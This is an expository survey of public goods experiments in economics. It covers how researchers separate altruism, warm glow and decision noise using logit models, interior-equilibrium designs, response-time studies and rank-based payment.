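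## Fitting altruism and noise to contribution data

Because altruism and noise affect giving in the linear game only through $s$, researchers have to watch people play several versions of the game to estimate the two separately, and the versions have to differ in the right way. Let $c$ be what a token costs its giver and $b$ what it brings the other players in total. In the running example $c$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 1.2. With no warm glow,

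$$s = \frac{c - \alpha b}{\mu}.$$

Raising $c$ by one while holding $b$ fixed raises $s$ by $1/\mu$, so we can estimate the noise $\mu$ from the change in giving. Raising $b$ by one while holding $c$ fixed lowers $s$ by $\alpha/\mu$, so we can estimate the altruism $\alpha$ once $\mu$ is known.

Researchers usually estimate $\alpha$ and $\mu$ by maximum likelihood. For each pair of trial values, they calculate $s$ for each version of the game and use the logit formula to find the probability of each observed gift. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data, and the estimates are the values of $\alpha$ and $\mu$ that maximize it. A gift of $x$ tokens contributes a factor proportional to $e^{-sx}$, so the likelihood depends on the gifts only through their total in each version. Ten people who each give half their tokens therefore produce the same likelihood as five who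 give everything and five who give nothing.

### Why raising the return is not enough

The marginal per-capita return $m$ is the easiest parameter to change, and giving reliably rises with it. But a higher $m$ both lowers the cost of giving and raises the benefit to others, so people might give more for either reason. In a group of four, for example, raising $m$ from 0.4 to 0.75 cuts the net cost of giving a token from 0.6 to 0.25 and raises the total benefit to the others from 1.2 to 2.25.

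If warm glow is ruled out in advance, the formula allows estimates of $\alpha$ and $\mu$ from changes in $m$ alone. Otherwise, warm glow can produce exactly the same contributions as altruism in such data. Suppose one group has four altruists with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\mu = 6$, and another has four people who care nothing for the others but have a warm glow of 0.375 and $\mu = 3.75$. Both groups have $s = 0.06$ at $m = 0.4$ and $s = -0.033$ at $m = 0.75$. They give the same amounts at every $m$, although their motives differ and the second group is more than a third less noisy.

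### Changing the size of the group

Adding people to a group at a fixed $m$ raises $b$ without changing $c$, and Anderson and colleagues used this variation to estimate their model. Their data are 1,640 contributions from the last five rounds of Isaac and Walker's (1988) sessions, with groups of 4 and 10, and of Isaac, Walker and Williams's cash sessions, with groups of 40. The estimated $\alpha$ is 0.067, so a typical player would pay at most 6.7 cents to give someone else a dollar. The estimated $\mu$ is 2.6 cents.

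If each token is worth one cent, these two numbers predict average giving of 7%, 19% and 63% of the endowment for groups of 4, 10 and 40 at $m = 0.3$. Observed giving was 6%, 23% and 58%. At this $m$ and $\alpha$, predicted giving exceeds half the endowment in groups of more than about 36.

Part of the rise in giving probably comes from differences in endowments rather than group size. At $m = 0.3$, people in groups of 4 had 62 tokens each and people in groups of 10 had 25. In the logit model, a selfish player with an error parameter of 2.6 cents gives about 3.7 tokens in either case, which is 6% of 62 tokens but 15% of 25. The endowments alone would therefore explain about half the gap between 6% and 23%. They cannot explain the groups of 40, whose members had 50 tokens each and gave 58%. The evidence for altruism depends heavily on those large groups, and at $m = 0.3$ it comes from only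 three ten-round sequences. The standard errors are very small (0.001 each), but they presumably treat all 1,640 gifts as separate observations, although each person made five and had seen the group's earlier giving.

The fit is worse at $m = 0.75$, where the same estimates predict that groups of 4 give 42% and groups of 10 give 56%, but group size has no effect in the data. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence of altruism when they used only the data with $m = 0.75$.

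They also tried adding warm glow, but its estimate was negative and statistically insignificant. This is weak evidence against warm glow because the estimates of altruism and warm glow had a correlation of −0.98, so a decrease in one could offset nearly any increase in the other with little loss of fit.

### Paying the giver and the others separately

Paying the giver a different amount from the pool than the other group members separates the cost of giving from its benefit more cleanly. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) did this in *Private costs and public benefits*, building on a 1992 design by Carter, Drainville and Poulin. Each token was worth 5 cents if kept. If given, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver (the internal return) and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member (the external return). Groups had two or four members. Giving nothing was still the dominant strategy in every treatment,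 because the giver lost 1 or 3 cents on each token.

The subjects were 32 undergraduates with no experience of public goods experiments. Each received a sheet with all ten treatments and decided how many of 25 tokens to contribute in each. A roll of a ten-sided die determined which treatment they were paid for. Each student made all ten decisions on one sheet without learning what anyone else had done, so they could not build a reputation or respond to other people's contributions. The sheet also let them compare treatments, and they revised 18% of their choices before handing in their sheets.

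The table lists the treatments by cost and then by total benefit to others. All returns are in cents. The last column gives the prediction of the linear model, which uses the same $\alpha$ and $\mu$ for everybody.

| Group size | Cost to giver | Each other person gets | Others get in total | Average gift (of 25) | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
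| 4 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 14.3 | 14.8 |

Three of these treatments are enough for a rough estimate of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ by hand. In groups of four where each token gave the others 6 cents in total, people contributed an average of 4.9 tokens when a token cost 3 cents and 10.7 when it cost 1 cent. The logit formula then gives $s = 0.177$ and $s = 0.032$. The two-cent difference in cost therefore changes $s$ by 0.145, or 0.072 for each cent, and $\mu$ is the reciprocal, about 14 cents. With the cost held at 1 cent, raising the others' total from 6 to 18 cents increases contributions to 14.3 tokens and lowers $s$ to −0.032, a change of 0.0054 for each cent of benefit. Dividing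 0.0054 by 0.072 gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.07.

Goeree and colleagues used maximum likelihood to fit all ten treatments at once and estimated $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\mu = 19$ cents. The altruism estimate is close to the one from the group-size data, although the people, payoffs and source of variation were all different. The error parameters are much further apart, at 2.6 and 19 cents. The 19-cent estimate comes from students deciding for the first time and without feedback, while the 2.6-cent estimate comes from the last five rounds of ten, when people had had time to settle down.

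Two treatments have average gifts of 14.3 and 14.5 tokens, above the 12.5 that noise alone allows. Neither is strong evidence on its own, because gifts varied so much between people that each average has a standard error of about 1.6 tokens, and the true average could be 12.5 in either treatment. The comparison across treatments is more convincing. A token cost 1 cent in seven of the ten treatments, and a selfish player with any amount of noise should give the same in all seven. Average gifts in those seven ranged from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens and mostly rose with the benefit to others.

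The linear model fits poorly in the two-person treatment where contributing a token costs 1 cent and gives the other person only 2 cents. It predicts an average contribution of 10.2 tokens, but people gave 6.7. No amount of altruism can fix this, since an error parameter of 19 cents implies 9.6 tokens even with $\alpha$ set to zero. With this much noise, a 1-cent loss has little effect on predicted contributions, but people in this treatment evidently responded to it more strongly. This treatment accounts for about 40% of the model's total squared error across the ten averages.

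Linear altruism also cannot distinguish between helping one person a lot and helping three people a little. In each of the table's three pairs of treatments with the same cost and total benefit, people gave more when the whole benefit went to one person (7.7 against 4.9, 11.7 against 10.7, and 14.5 against 10.6). Goeree and colleagues therefore tried making utility depend on the logarithms of a player's own earnings and of the others' earnings, with a weight of 0.13 on the others. This version predicts a gap in the right direction for each pair, though usually a smaller one than they observed. Its log-likelihood is barely higher than the linear model's (−1010.6 against −1011.3), so the reason to prefer it is that it better matches the treatment averages.

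Beliefs matter again in this version, because what the others give affects how rich everyone is, and so how much a player values an extra cent for the others. The prediction therefore has to be an equilibrium in which players' beliefs are correct.

Goeree and colleagues also tested the linear and logarithmic models on new data, using their earlier estimates to predict what twelve students would give in eight decisions in groups of 2, 4 and 12. The logarithmic model predicted the averages well, including the change when groups grew from 4 to 12, while the linear model exaggerated that change. The sample was small, but predicting new data without new parameters is a harder test than fitting the original data. Doubling the endowment made little difference to the percentage that people gave, although the selfish version of the logit model implies that this percentage should fall.

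### How much of the giving is noise

The giving cannot be divided uniquely between altruism and noise, because their effects overlap. Setting $\alpha$ to zero in the fitted linear model while leaving $\mu$ at 19 cents lowers the average gift over the ten treatments from 10.6 tokens to 8.4, so noise alone would produce about four fifths of it. If the noise is removed instead and $\alpha$ stays at 0.10, everybody gives all 25 tokens in the three treatments where the others gain more than ten times what the giver loses, and nothing in the other seven. The average is then 7.5 tokens, so altruism alone would produce about 70% of the giving. Without altruism, however, the predicted gifts do not respond to the size of the benefit to others.

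The linear model of Goeree and colleagues tracks the treatment averages quite closely but predicts individual choices only slightly better than random guessing. Its likelihood corresponds to an average probability of about 4.2% for the gift a person actually chose (a geometric mean over the 320 choices), compared with 3.8% for a random guess among the 26 possible gifts.

*Structural modeling of altruistic giving* (Breitmoser, 2010) refitted the same data with several kinds of model. In one, people always choose the best option given their altruism, but their altruism varies randomly from one decision to the next. This model did worse than random guessing. To match the treatment averages, the altruism weight would have to differ about ninefold between treatments. Models that put the randomness in the comparison of options, as logit does, fit much better.

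### Letting people err in both directions

In all these experiments, a selfish player can err only by giving too much. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey argued that this bias makes noise look like generosity, and they designed a game that removes it. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), they gave each player in a group of four a private value for tokens kept, redrawn every round from the whole numbers 1 to 20. A token put in the pool paid each member a fixed amount $V$ of 3, 6, 10 or 15. Players had one token to keep or give in some sessions and nine in others.

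A selfish player should give whenever the private value $r$ is below $V$ and keep whenever it is above. The ratio $r/V$ corresponds to $1/m$ and changes from round to round for the same person, so Palfrey and Prisbrey could look for each person's cut-point, the ratio at which that person switches from giving to keeping. The cut-point is 1 for a selfish player, higher for a generous one and lower for a spiteful one. Choices on the wrong side of a person's own cut-point count as errors, whether the person gave or kept.

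For the Caltech subjects taken together, the best single cut-point was 1.1, a little above the selfish cut-point, and it misclassified 12.5% of decisions. When giving was the selfish choice, people failed to give only 4% of the time. Subjects appear more generous when their errors are modelled with a probit curve, which assumes the errors are normally distributed. The probit estimate of the point at which people are as likely to give as to keep is 1.64 for inexperienced players and 1.40 for those playing a second sequence.

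Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, repeated the design with 48 first-year economics students in Barcelona, nine tokens a round, and $V$ equal to 6 or 10. The best common cut-point was now exactly 1. They also estimated a separate cut-point for each student in each of four treatments. About 30% of the 192 cut-points were exactly selfish, two thirds lay within 3 points of the selfish one, and the rest split evenly between clearly generous and clearly spiteful. Students gave an average of about 3.6 of 9 tokens in both the first five and the last five rounds.

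Palfrey and Prisbrey then excluded every decision in which giving was the selfish choice, leaving only the situations that a standard experiment creates. The remaining data showed the familiar pattern of substantial giving that declined over the rounds. They argue that the standard design reveals only errors toward giving too much, which researchers have mistaken for altruism.

This conclusion may not carry over to the standard game. Palfrey and Prisbrey ran one extra session at Caltech in which everybody had the same ratio of 3.33 throughout, and the results looked like Isaac and Walker's, with high early giving that then fell. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's usual design, where token values changed, players followed the selfish rule without error in 45% of ten-round sequences, against 9% in Isaac and Walker's data. So players seem to behave more selfishly when token values keep changing, perhaps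 because the changes draw attention to the trade-off. Palfrey and Prisbrey found no explanation that satisfied them. They ruled out the idea that private values stop people from signalling generosity, because revealing everyone's values to the group made almost no difference.

### Altruism or warm glow

*Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997), the published version of the Caltech study, tested directly for warm glow and altruism. It found warm glow that differed between people and was small on average, and it rejected altruism. Anderson and colleagues found altruism and no warm glow. The two sets of estimates imply nearly the same behaviour, even though the findings seem to contradict each other.

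In the Caltech estimates, warm glow is worth about 2.2 points per token, so a player gives when $r$ is below $V + 2.2$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.067 and three other people in the group, altruism adds about a fifth to $V$, so a player gives when $r$ is below $1.2V$. The altruistic bonus is 0.6 points when $V$ is 3, 1.2 when it is 6, 2.0 when it is 10 and 3.0 when it is 15, for an average of 1.7, not far from the constant 2.2. Anderson and colleagues checked the eighty possible pairs of $r$ and $V$ and found that the two rules clearly disagree at only three. At those points a player has at most a couple of cents at stake, so noise is likely to outweigh either motive.

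The designs also differ in how much they vary the benefit that a contribution produces. The Caltech groups always had four members, while Anderson and colleagues' groups ranged from 4 to 40. They suggest that altruism is more likely to show up in data with low values of $m$ and a wide range of group sizes. Consistent with this, altruism vanished in their own data when they kept only the sessions at $m = 0.75$.

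The experiment with separate returns is the better test of altruism against warm glow, because the benefit to others varies from 2 to 18 cents while the cost stays at 1 cent. Warm glow alone cannot explain any change in giving over that range. Goeree and colleagues fitted a warm-glow model with a log-likelihood of −1020.2, against −1011.3 for an altruism model with the same number of parameters. The error parameter in the warm-glow model rose to 26 cents, because the model could fit the response to other people's gains only as noise. When they allowed both motives, the warm-glow estimate was slightly negative and insignificant. These results make it hard to explain all generosity in these games by the pleasure of giving, though they don't show that warm glow is absent from the Caltech data.

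### When people differ

All the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\mu$ so far assume that everyone is equally altruistic, which pushes the estimate of noise up. Suppose half of a group always gives everything and the other half always gives nothing. Nobody is making errors, but the average gift is exactly half the endowment, which a model with one type of person can match by making choice completely random. A model with two types, half strong altruists and half selfish players, can explain the same data with no noise.

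Corazzini and Tyszler (2015), in *Preference for Efficiency or Confusion*, found a reversal of this kind. They fitted a quantal response model to a public goods experiment in which people had different endowments and incomplete information about one another. Players in the model may care about the group's total earnings, which the paper calls a preference for efficiency. When they assumed that everyone cared equally, noise explained most of the giving, and in an earlier version of the paper, *Love for efficiency or confusion* (2010), the estimated concern for efficiency disappeared. When they let that concern differ between people, most subjects' contributions were compatible with a preference for efficiency. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, clearly favoured the model that allowed these differences.

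Fitting altruism individually reduced the noise much less in the experiment with separate returns. When Goeree and colleagues fitted an altruism parameter for each student, the error parameter fell only from 19 to 17 cents. The altruism estimates ranged from −0.5 to 0.45 with a mean of 0.12, and 23 of the 29 were positive, whereas generosity and spite were spread symmetrically in Barcelona. The 29 estimates exclude three students who gave nothing in any treatment, because any low enough value of $\alpha$ would fit them.

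Their data sheets show why the noise remained. One student gave all 25 tokens in six treatments and cut back sharply when giving cost 3 cents and the others gained little, as a consistent altruist would. Others gave between 10 and 20 tokens almost regardless of the treatment, and some varied their contributions with no obvious pattern. Individual altruism parameters can account for steady differences between people, but not for one person's erratic choices, which remain as noise.

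The design probably matters as well. The ten treatments varied cost and benefit separately, so altruism could be estimated from the averages even in a model with identical people. Differences in endowment, a main feature of Corazzini and Tyszler's data, do not allow this in the linear game, because $s$ does not depend on the endowment. If little else varied, altruism and noise would have been almost impossible to separate in a model with identical people.

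Breitmoser sorted the students into a few types, each with its own preferences and its own noise, and compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Random guessing scored 1043, and a logit model scored 1018 with one type, 936 with two and 915 with four, so most of the improvement came from adding the second type. Breitmoser also fitted the models to seven treatments and used them to predict the other three. On those, random guessing scored 313, the one-type model 311 and the four-type model 288. The one-type model, which treats everyone as a single representative player, therefore predicted individual gifts in new treatments about as badly as random guessing.

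Even so, a simple regression of gifts on group size and returns, with two types of people and no theory of choice, scored 280 on the new treatments and beat every ordinary logit model. The only model that did better, with a score of 275, was a variant of logit in which the errors for neighbouring gifts are correlated, so a person who finds 10 tokens attractive probably also likes 11. Ordinary logit treats 10 and 11 as no more related than 0 and 25.

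## Experiments that move the equilibrium away from zero

Palfrey and Prisbrey varied the value of a kept token so that selfish players could give too much or too little by mistake. Other researchers change the payoffs so that a selfish player should give part of the endowment, which makes the equilibrium interior. Someone who chooses at random will usually give more than the equilibrium amount when that amount is low and less when it is high. An altruist will give more than a selfish player in both cases.

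### A pool whose return falls as it grows

The usual way to get an interior equilibrium is to let the return on the pool fall as the pool fills up. Anderson and colleagues analyse the payoff

$$\pi_i = w - x_i + mX - cX^2,$$

where $X$ is the group's total giving and $c$ is now a small positive constant that sets how fast the return falls. One more token costs the giver 1 and brings back about $m - 2cX$. If $m$ is above 1, the first tokens are worth giving even for a selfish player, and giving stops paying when the total reaches

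$$X^* = \frac{m-1}{2c}.$$

Only the total contribution matters, so every way of dividing $X^*$ among the players is a Nash equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player gives $x^* = X^*/n$. Players no longer have a dominant strategy. A player who expects the others to give $S$ tokens in total should give $X^* - S$, or nothing if $S$ exceeds $X^*$.

Beliefs therefore matter to a logit player too. Multiplying out $cX^2$ produces a term $2cx_iS$, in which the player's own gift is multiplied by what the others give, so it does not cancel as it did in the linear game. Completing the square gives the density

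$$f(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{\mu}\bigl(x-(X^*-S)\bigr)^2\right), \qquad 0 \le x \le w.$$

This is a normal curve, truncated at zero and at the endowment, that peaks at the best response to $S$. In equilibrium the players' expectations are correct, so $S$ must equal $n-1$ times the mean of this curve. Anderson and colleagues prove that exactly one curve satisfies this condition, even though the game has a continuum of Nash equilibria.

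They also prove that average giving lies between $x^*$ and half the endowment. Suppose $x^*$ is below half the endowment. If players gave $x^*$ or less on average, each player's best response would be at least $x^*$. Because there is more room to err above $x^*$ than below it, average giving would then be above $x^*$, which contradicts the assumption. If they gave half the endowment or more on average, the best response would be below half, and so would average giving, which is also a contradiction. The same argument works in reverse when $x^*$ is above half the endowment.

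Claudia Keser used a simpler variant in 1996, in which each additional token a player keeps is worth less and the return on the pool stays constant. Giving $x^*$ is then a dominant strategy, and the logit density is a truncated normal curve that peaks at $x^*$ whatever players believe.

### Where altruism and noise disagree

Altruism without noise changes the equilibrium total in the quadratic game to

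$$X^*(\alpha) = \frac{1}{2c}\left(m - \frac{1}{1+\alpha(n-1)}\right),$$

which is above $X^*$ for any positive $\alpha$. Altruists should give more than the selfish amount wherever it lies, and nothing in their preferences would make them give less. Noise predicts over-giving when the selfish equilibrium is below the midpoint, none when it is at the midpoint, and under-giving when it is above.

Anderson and colleagues doubt that under-giving comes from envious players, who dislike others' gains. They think it "strains the imagination somewhat" that envious players would offset altruists almost exactly when the equilibrium is at the midpoint, as this explanation requires.

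Random level-0 players and logit noise both place average giving between the equilibrium and the midpoint. In Keser's game everyone above level 0 gives $x^*$, so average giving with random level-0 players is $f(0)\,w/2 + (1-f(0))\,x^*$. The direction of deviations from the equilibrium can therefore help to separate mistakes from altruism, but not level-0 play from logit noise.

### What people gave

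Mark Isaac and James Walker gave each player 62 tokens and used the quadratic payoff to set the symmetric equilibrium at 12, 31 or 50 tokens. Anderson and colleagues report that people gave more than the equilibrium amount when it was 12, about that amount when it was 31, and less when it was 50. In *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund report average contributions of around half the endowment for both the low and the middle equilibrium. They give a similar figure for an experiment by Sefton and Steinberg with the equilibrium at a quarter of the endowment.

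The table also includes the experiment with groups of five and ten in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good with Diminishing Marginal Returns* (Laury, Walker and Williams, 1999). All figures are percentages of the endowment.

| Experiment | Selfish equilibrium | Average giving | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker, low | 19 | about 50 | about +30 |
| Isaac and Walker, middle | 50 | about 50 | about 0 |
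| Isaac and Walker, high | 80 | between 50 and 80 | negative, less than 30 |
| Sefton and Steinberg | 25 | about 50 | about +25 |
| Laury and colleagues, groups of 5 | 16 | 35 | +19 |
| Laury and colleagues, groups of 10 | 8 | 24 | +16 |
| Keser, last five rounds | 35 | 45 | +10 |

Isaac and Walker's high treatment is the only treatment in the table with an equilibrium above the midpoint, and so the only one that altruism alone cannot explain. Keser argued that errors in her game should cancel out because players can err in either direction, so over-giving must have another cause. Anderson and colleagues reply that errors do not cancel when players can give up to 13 tokens above the equilibrium but only 7 below it.

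In the group-size experiment, each player had 125 tokens and the selfish Nash equilibrium total was 100 for both group sizes, so the symmetric equilibrium was 20 tokens each in groups of five and 10 each in groups of ten. People gave 43 tokens on average in the smaller groups and 31 in the larger ones, and the group total rose from 217 to 306. Anderson and colleagues prove that the logit equilibrium predicts both the fall in individual giving and the rise in the total without any altruism.

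The model matches the sizes of the effects as well as their directions. To match the 43 tokens given in groups of five, it needs enough noise that giving all 125 tokens is about an eighth as likely as giving nothing. With the same noise and payoff function, the logit equilibrium for groups of ten is about 32 tokens, close to the 31 observed. This is only one prediction, but the model had no free parameters left to fit it.

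The cognitive hierarchy model does worse. A level-1 player in a group of five expects 250 tokens from the other four and gives nothing. With $\tau = 1.5$, the predicted population average is 19 tokens in groups of five and 14 in groups of ten, far below what people gave. To reach 43 in groups of five, 69% of players must be at level 0, and everyone else then expects the others to give more than enough and gives nothing. The same holds in groups of ten, so the model predicts 43 there as well and misses the fall in average giving. In the plain level-k model, a level-2 player oddly supplies all 100 tokens alone, because they expect the others to give nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the averages come from repeated play and these models are meant for first encounters.

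Some of the evidence is hard to explain by noise alone. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2001), in *Strength of the Social Dilemma in a Public Goods Experiment*, extended Keser's design by setting the dominant strategy at 35, 50, 65 or 80% of the endowment. A higher equilibrium weakens the dilemma because it brings the selfish choice closer to what is best for the group. Average giving rose with the equilibrium, but the rate of over-giving did not change systematically. If over-giving were all error, it should have vanished at 50% and turned into under-giving at 65 and 80%. The fairly steady over-giving they found is closer to what altruism predicts.

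### Fast and slow deciders

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported that people who decide quickly in the standard game give more, and took this as evidence that generosity is intuitive. But the same correlation would appear without any generosity if people who decide quickly make more mistakes. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016) tested this explanation in *Error Prone Inference from Response Time* by moving the equilibrium away from zero.

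They gave each of 160 students 10 dollars and put them in groups of four. Every dollar a student gave brought each of the other three 25 cents. What it brought the giver depended on the treatment and on how much they had already given:

| Dollar given | Giver's net gain, low equilibrium | Giver's net gain, high equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | +$1.45 | +$0.12 |
| 4th to 7th | −$0.25 | +$0.25 |
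| 8th and 9th | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 10th | −$3.25 | −$1.25 |

Because the net gain is constant over each stretch and changes only at a few points, economists call this a piecewise-linear game. The dominant strategy for a selfish player is to give 3 dollars in the low treatment and 7 in the high one. Group earnings are highest in both treatments when everyone gives 9. Anyone who gives less than the equilibrium amount lowers their own earnings and everyone else's, so neither selfishness nor generosity can explain the choice and Recalde and colleagues count it as a mistake. (Replacing the other players with computers is another way to expose mistakes, since no one is there to benefit.)

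In the first decision, people gave an average of 5.06 dollars in the low treatment, 2.06 above the equilibrium, and 6.57 in the high treatment, 0.43 below it. Those who took a minute longer to decide gave 1.14 dollars less when the equilibrium was low and 0.96 more when it was high. Recalde and colleagues also split people at the median response time of 41.5 seconds. Fast deciders gave 5.54 dollars in the low treatment and 6.08 in the high one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow deciders gave 4.56 and 7.05. If quick decisions revealed a generous instinct, fast deciders should have given more than slow ones in both treatments, but they did so only in the low one.

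Fast deciders also made 24 of the 33 outright mistakes and 13 of the 14 gifts of 10 dollars. Giving the tenth dollar lowers the group's total earnings, but a very generous person might still give it because the others gain. Recalde and colleagues therefore ran a version in which giving the tenth dollar lowered everyone's earnings. People gave 10 dollars at least as often as before (10% in the low treatment and 15% in the high one, compared with 8% and 10% in the original version), and most of them were again fast deciders.

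A simpler pair of games gave a similar result. In one, 40 people played the standard linear game with 8 dollars each and an $m$ of 0.5. In the other, 36 people played the same game with a bonus of 60 cents for each dollar they gave, which made giving everything the dominant strategy. Fast deciders gave 3.41 dollars without the bonus and 2.86 with it, while slow deciders gave 4.09 and 6.07. Fast deciders did not give significantly more than slow ones in the standard game, so this experiment did not reproduce the correlation that started the debate.

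The evidence that fast deciders are indifferent to the payoffs comes from small samples, with about 40 fast deciders in each of the first two treatments and fewer in the simpler games. Samples this small could miss a moderate response, and the 54-cent difference in the first pair is in the direction expected if fast deciders do respond to payoffs.

### Random play or costly mistakes

In Recalde and colleagues' low treatment, giving a dollar too little costs 1.45, but giving a dollar too much costs only 0.25. A logit player should therefore rarely give too little, whereas a level-0 player ignores the difference.

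The table compares the first decisions with two simple selfish models. In the first, 71% of people choose at random and the rest choose exactly the equilibrium. This model matches the observed share of equilibrium choices in both treatments. The second, a logit model with an error parameter of 60 cents, matches that share in the low treatment.

| Gift | Observed | 71% random, rest exact | Logit |
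|---|---|---|---|
| Low: under $3 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Low: $3 (equilibrium) | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Low: $4 to $8 | 48% | 32% | 59% |
| Low: $9 | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Low: $10 | 8% | 6% | under 1% |
| High: under $7 | 36% | 45% | 54% |
| High: $7 (equilibrium) | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| High: $8 | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| High: $9 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| High: $10 | 10% | 6% | 1% |

If people chose at random, about one in five would give less than 3 dollars in the low treatment, but only one in twenty did. The logit model predicts this correctly. But it also predicts that almost nobody will give 10 dollars, since the last dollar alone costs 3.25, and yet 6 of the 80 people did. Some people evidently pay little attention to the payoffs, but they do not choose uniformly either. Uniform choice would mean giving 5 dollars on average, and fast deciders gave more than that in both treatments.

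Keser's data are mixed in the same way. A logit curve wide enough to produce her average gift of 8.9 tokens would put only about 6% of gifts at exactly 7 tokens, the equilibrium amount. Her players gave exactly 7 tokens 27% of the time over all 25 rounds. If the average came from a mix of random choosers and players who always gave 7, 63% of players would have to be random, and about 40% of gifts would be exactly 7. The observed share falls between the two predictions, as one would expect if some people were careful and others were not. When Anderson and colleagues give each player their own error parameter, players who make less noisy choices have average gifts closer to the equilibrium.

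Neither kind of selfish noise accounts for all the over-giving. Across all rounds of Menietti and colleagues' four-player piecewise-linear games, people gave an average of $1.08 too much when the equilibrium was low and $0.33 too little when it was high. If the $0.33 shortfall is pure error, and errors are equally large in both games, error explains only about 30% of the over-giving at the low equilibrium.

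That estimate is probably too low, because generosity may have raised some gifts above 7 dollars in the high treatment and offset part of the effect of error. If generosity raised giving equally in both treatments, error would account for 0.71 of the 1.08 dollars, or about 65%. The true share is probably between the two figures, since giving above the equilibrium was more expensive in the high treatment and generous people had fewer ways to do it.

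### Are the payoffs hard to read?

People choose the equilibrium more often in some interior games than in others. In Isaac and Walker's quadratic games, 12, 14 and 20% of choices were at the symmetric equilibrium in the low, middle and high treatments. The rates in Willinger and Ziegelmeyer's four treatments were 17, 24, 30 and 40%. Menietti and colleagues found rates of 51% in four-person piecewise-linear games with a low equilibrium, 59% in those with a high one, and 70% in two-person versions. Outright mistakes were rare in the two-person games (11% of gifts were too small) and in the four-person games with a low equilibrium (1%), but not in those with a high one (24%). The two-person groups gave $3.18 on average, compared with an equilibrium of $3.

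Menietti and colleagues give two reasons why people deviate from the equilibrium under quadratic payoffs: the payoffs are less transparent, and the incentive to choose exactly the equilibrium weakens as a player gets near it. The second reason doesn't require confusion. In Keser's game, being one token off costs a hundredth of what being ten tokens off costs, so a logit player's choices will scatter widely around the equilibrium. In the piecewise-linear game, the first dollar away from the equilibrium always costs at least 25 cents. The same error parameter could therefore produce few equilibrium choices in Keser's game and many in the piecewise-linear game.

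The cost of giving more than the equilibrium amount does not fully explain how often people choose the equilibrium. In the standard game with an $m$ of 0.5, each dollar given costs the giver 50 cents, twice the cost of the first dollar over 3 in the low piecewise-linear game. Yet only 20% of people chose the equilibrium in their first decision in the standard game, compared with 35% in the piecewise-linear game. Generosity may be part of the reason, since every gift in the standard game helps the group. Players of the piecewise-linear game also saw a table of payoffs and first completed a tutorial on how to read it, which may have helped them understand the game. Recalde and colleagues raise the possibility that such a table also makes people think less about others.

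Sefton and Steinberg's results also suggest that people have more trouble with the payoffs than with predicting other players. When the equilibrium was a dominant strategy, 18% of choices matched it, compared with 12% when it depended on what others gave. If predicting others were the main difficulty, a dominant strategy should have helped much more.

Practice reduces errors, but how much depends on the game. In Recalde and colleagues' experiment, equilibrium choices rose over ten further rounds with changing partners, from 35 to 69% in the low treatment and from 36 to 79% in the high treatment. Average giving fell towards 3 dollars in the low treatment and rose towards 7 in the high treatment. Increasing selfishness could explain the fall but not the rise. In the standard game, equilibrium choices rose from 20 to 70%, but in the version with the bonus for giving they stayed at 25%.

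Recalde and colleagues suggest that the payoffs in the bonus game mislead players. If one person gives all $8 and the other three give nothing, the giver earns $8.80 and the others earn $12 each. A player who compares earnings within the group will conclude that keeping the money earns more, although each of the other three would have earned 80 cents more by giving everything.

Some of the noise does seem to reflect lasting differences between people. Those who decided quickly the first time gave about 23 cents more than slow deciders over the next ten rounds of the low treatment, and about 75 cents less in the high treatment. They were also less able to identify the dominant strategy in a questionnaire at the end. Because people in these treatments chose their own pace, the results do not show whether deciding quickly causes mistakes or whether people who find the payoffs confusing stop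 trying to work them out sooner.

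## Experiments that remove the reasons for generosity

In the standard game every token a player gives helps somebody, so a gift made by mistake looks the same as a generous one. Experimenters can separate the two by also running a version in which giving helps nobody the player has reason to care about. They count whatever people still give in that version as a mistake and subtract it from what people give in the standard game to estimate generosity.

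The subtraction works only if people make the same mistakes in both versions. Even then, if half of the giving remains when generosity has no purpose, generosity alone could have produced more than the other half, because the effects of noise and altruism overlap.

### Paying players by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, removed the purpose of generosity by changing how he paid the players. Forty economics students played the ordinary game for ten rounds, in groups of five that changed every round, with 60 tokens each and an $m$ of 0.5. Another 40 faced the same decisions, but their cash depended only on how their earnings ranked within the group. The top earner got 95 cents for the round and the others got 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents, with ties sharing the average. Giving nothing is still the best way to rank first, but the five players always divide 4 dollars,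 so cooperating cannot make the group richer.

Seeing one's rank might change behaviour even when rank does not affect pay, so another 40 students saw their ranks but earned the ordinary payoffs.

| | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay, rank shown | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average giving, all rounds | 44% | 23% | 13% |
| Average giving, round 1 | 56% | 46% | 33% |
| Average giving, round 10 | 27% | 9% | 5% |
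| Choices of exactly zero | 28% | 43% | 75% |

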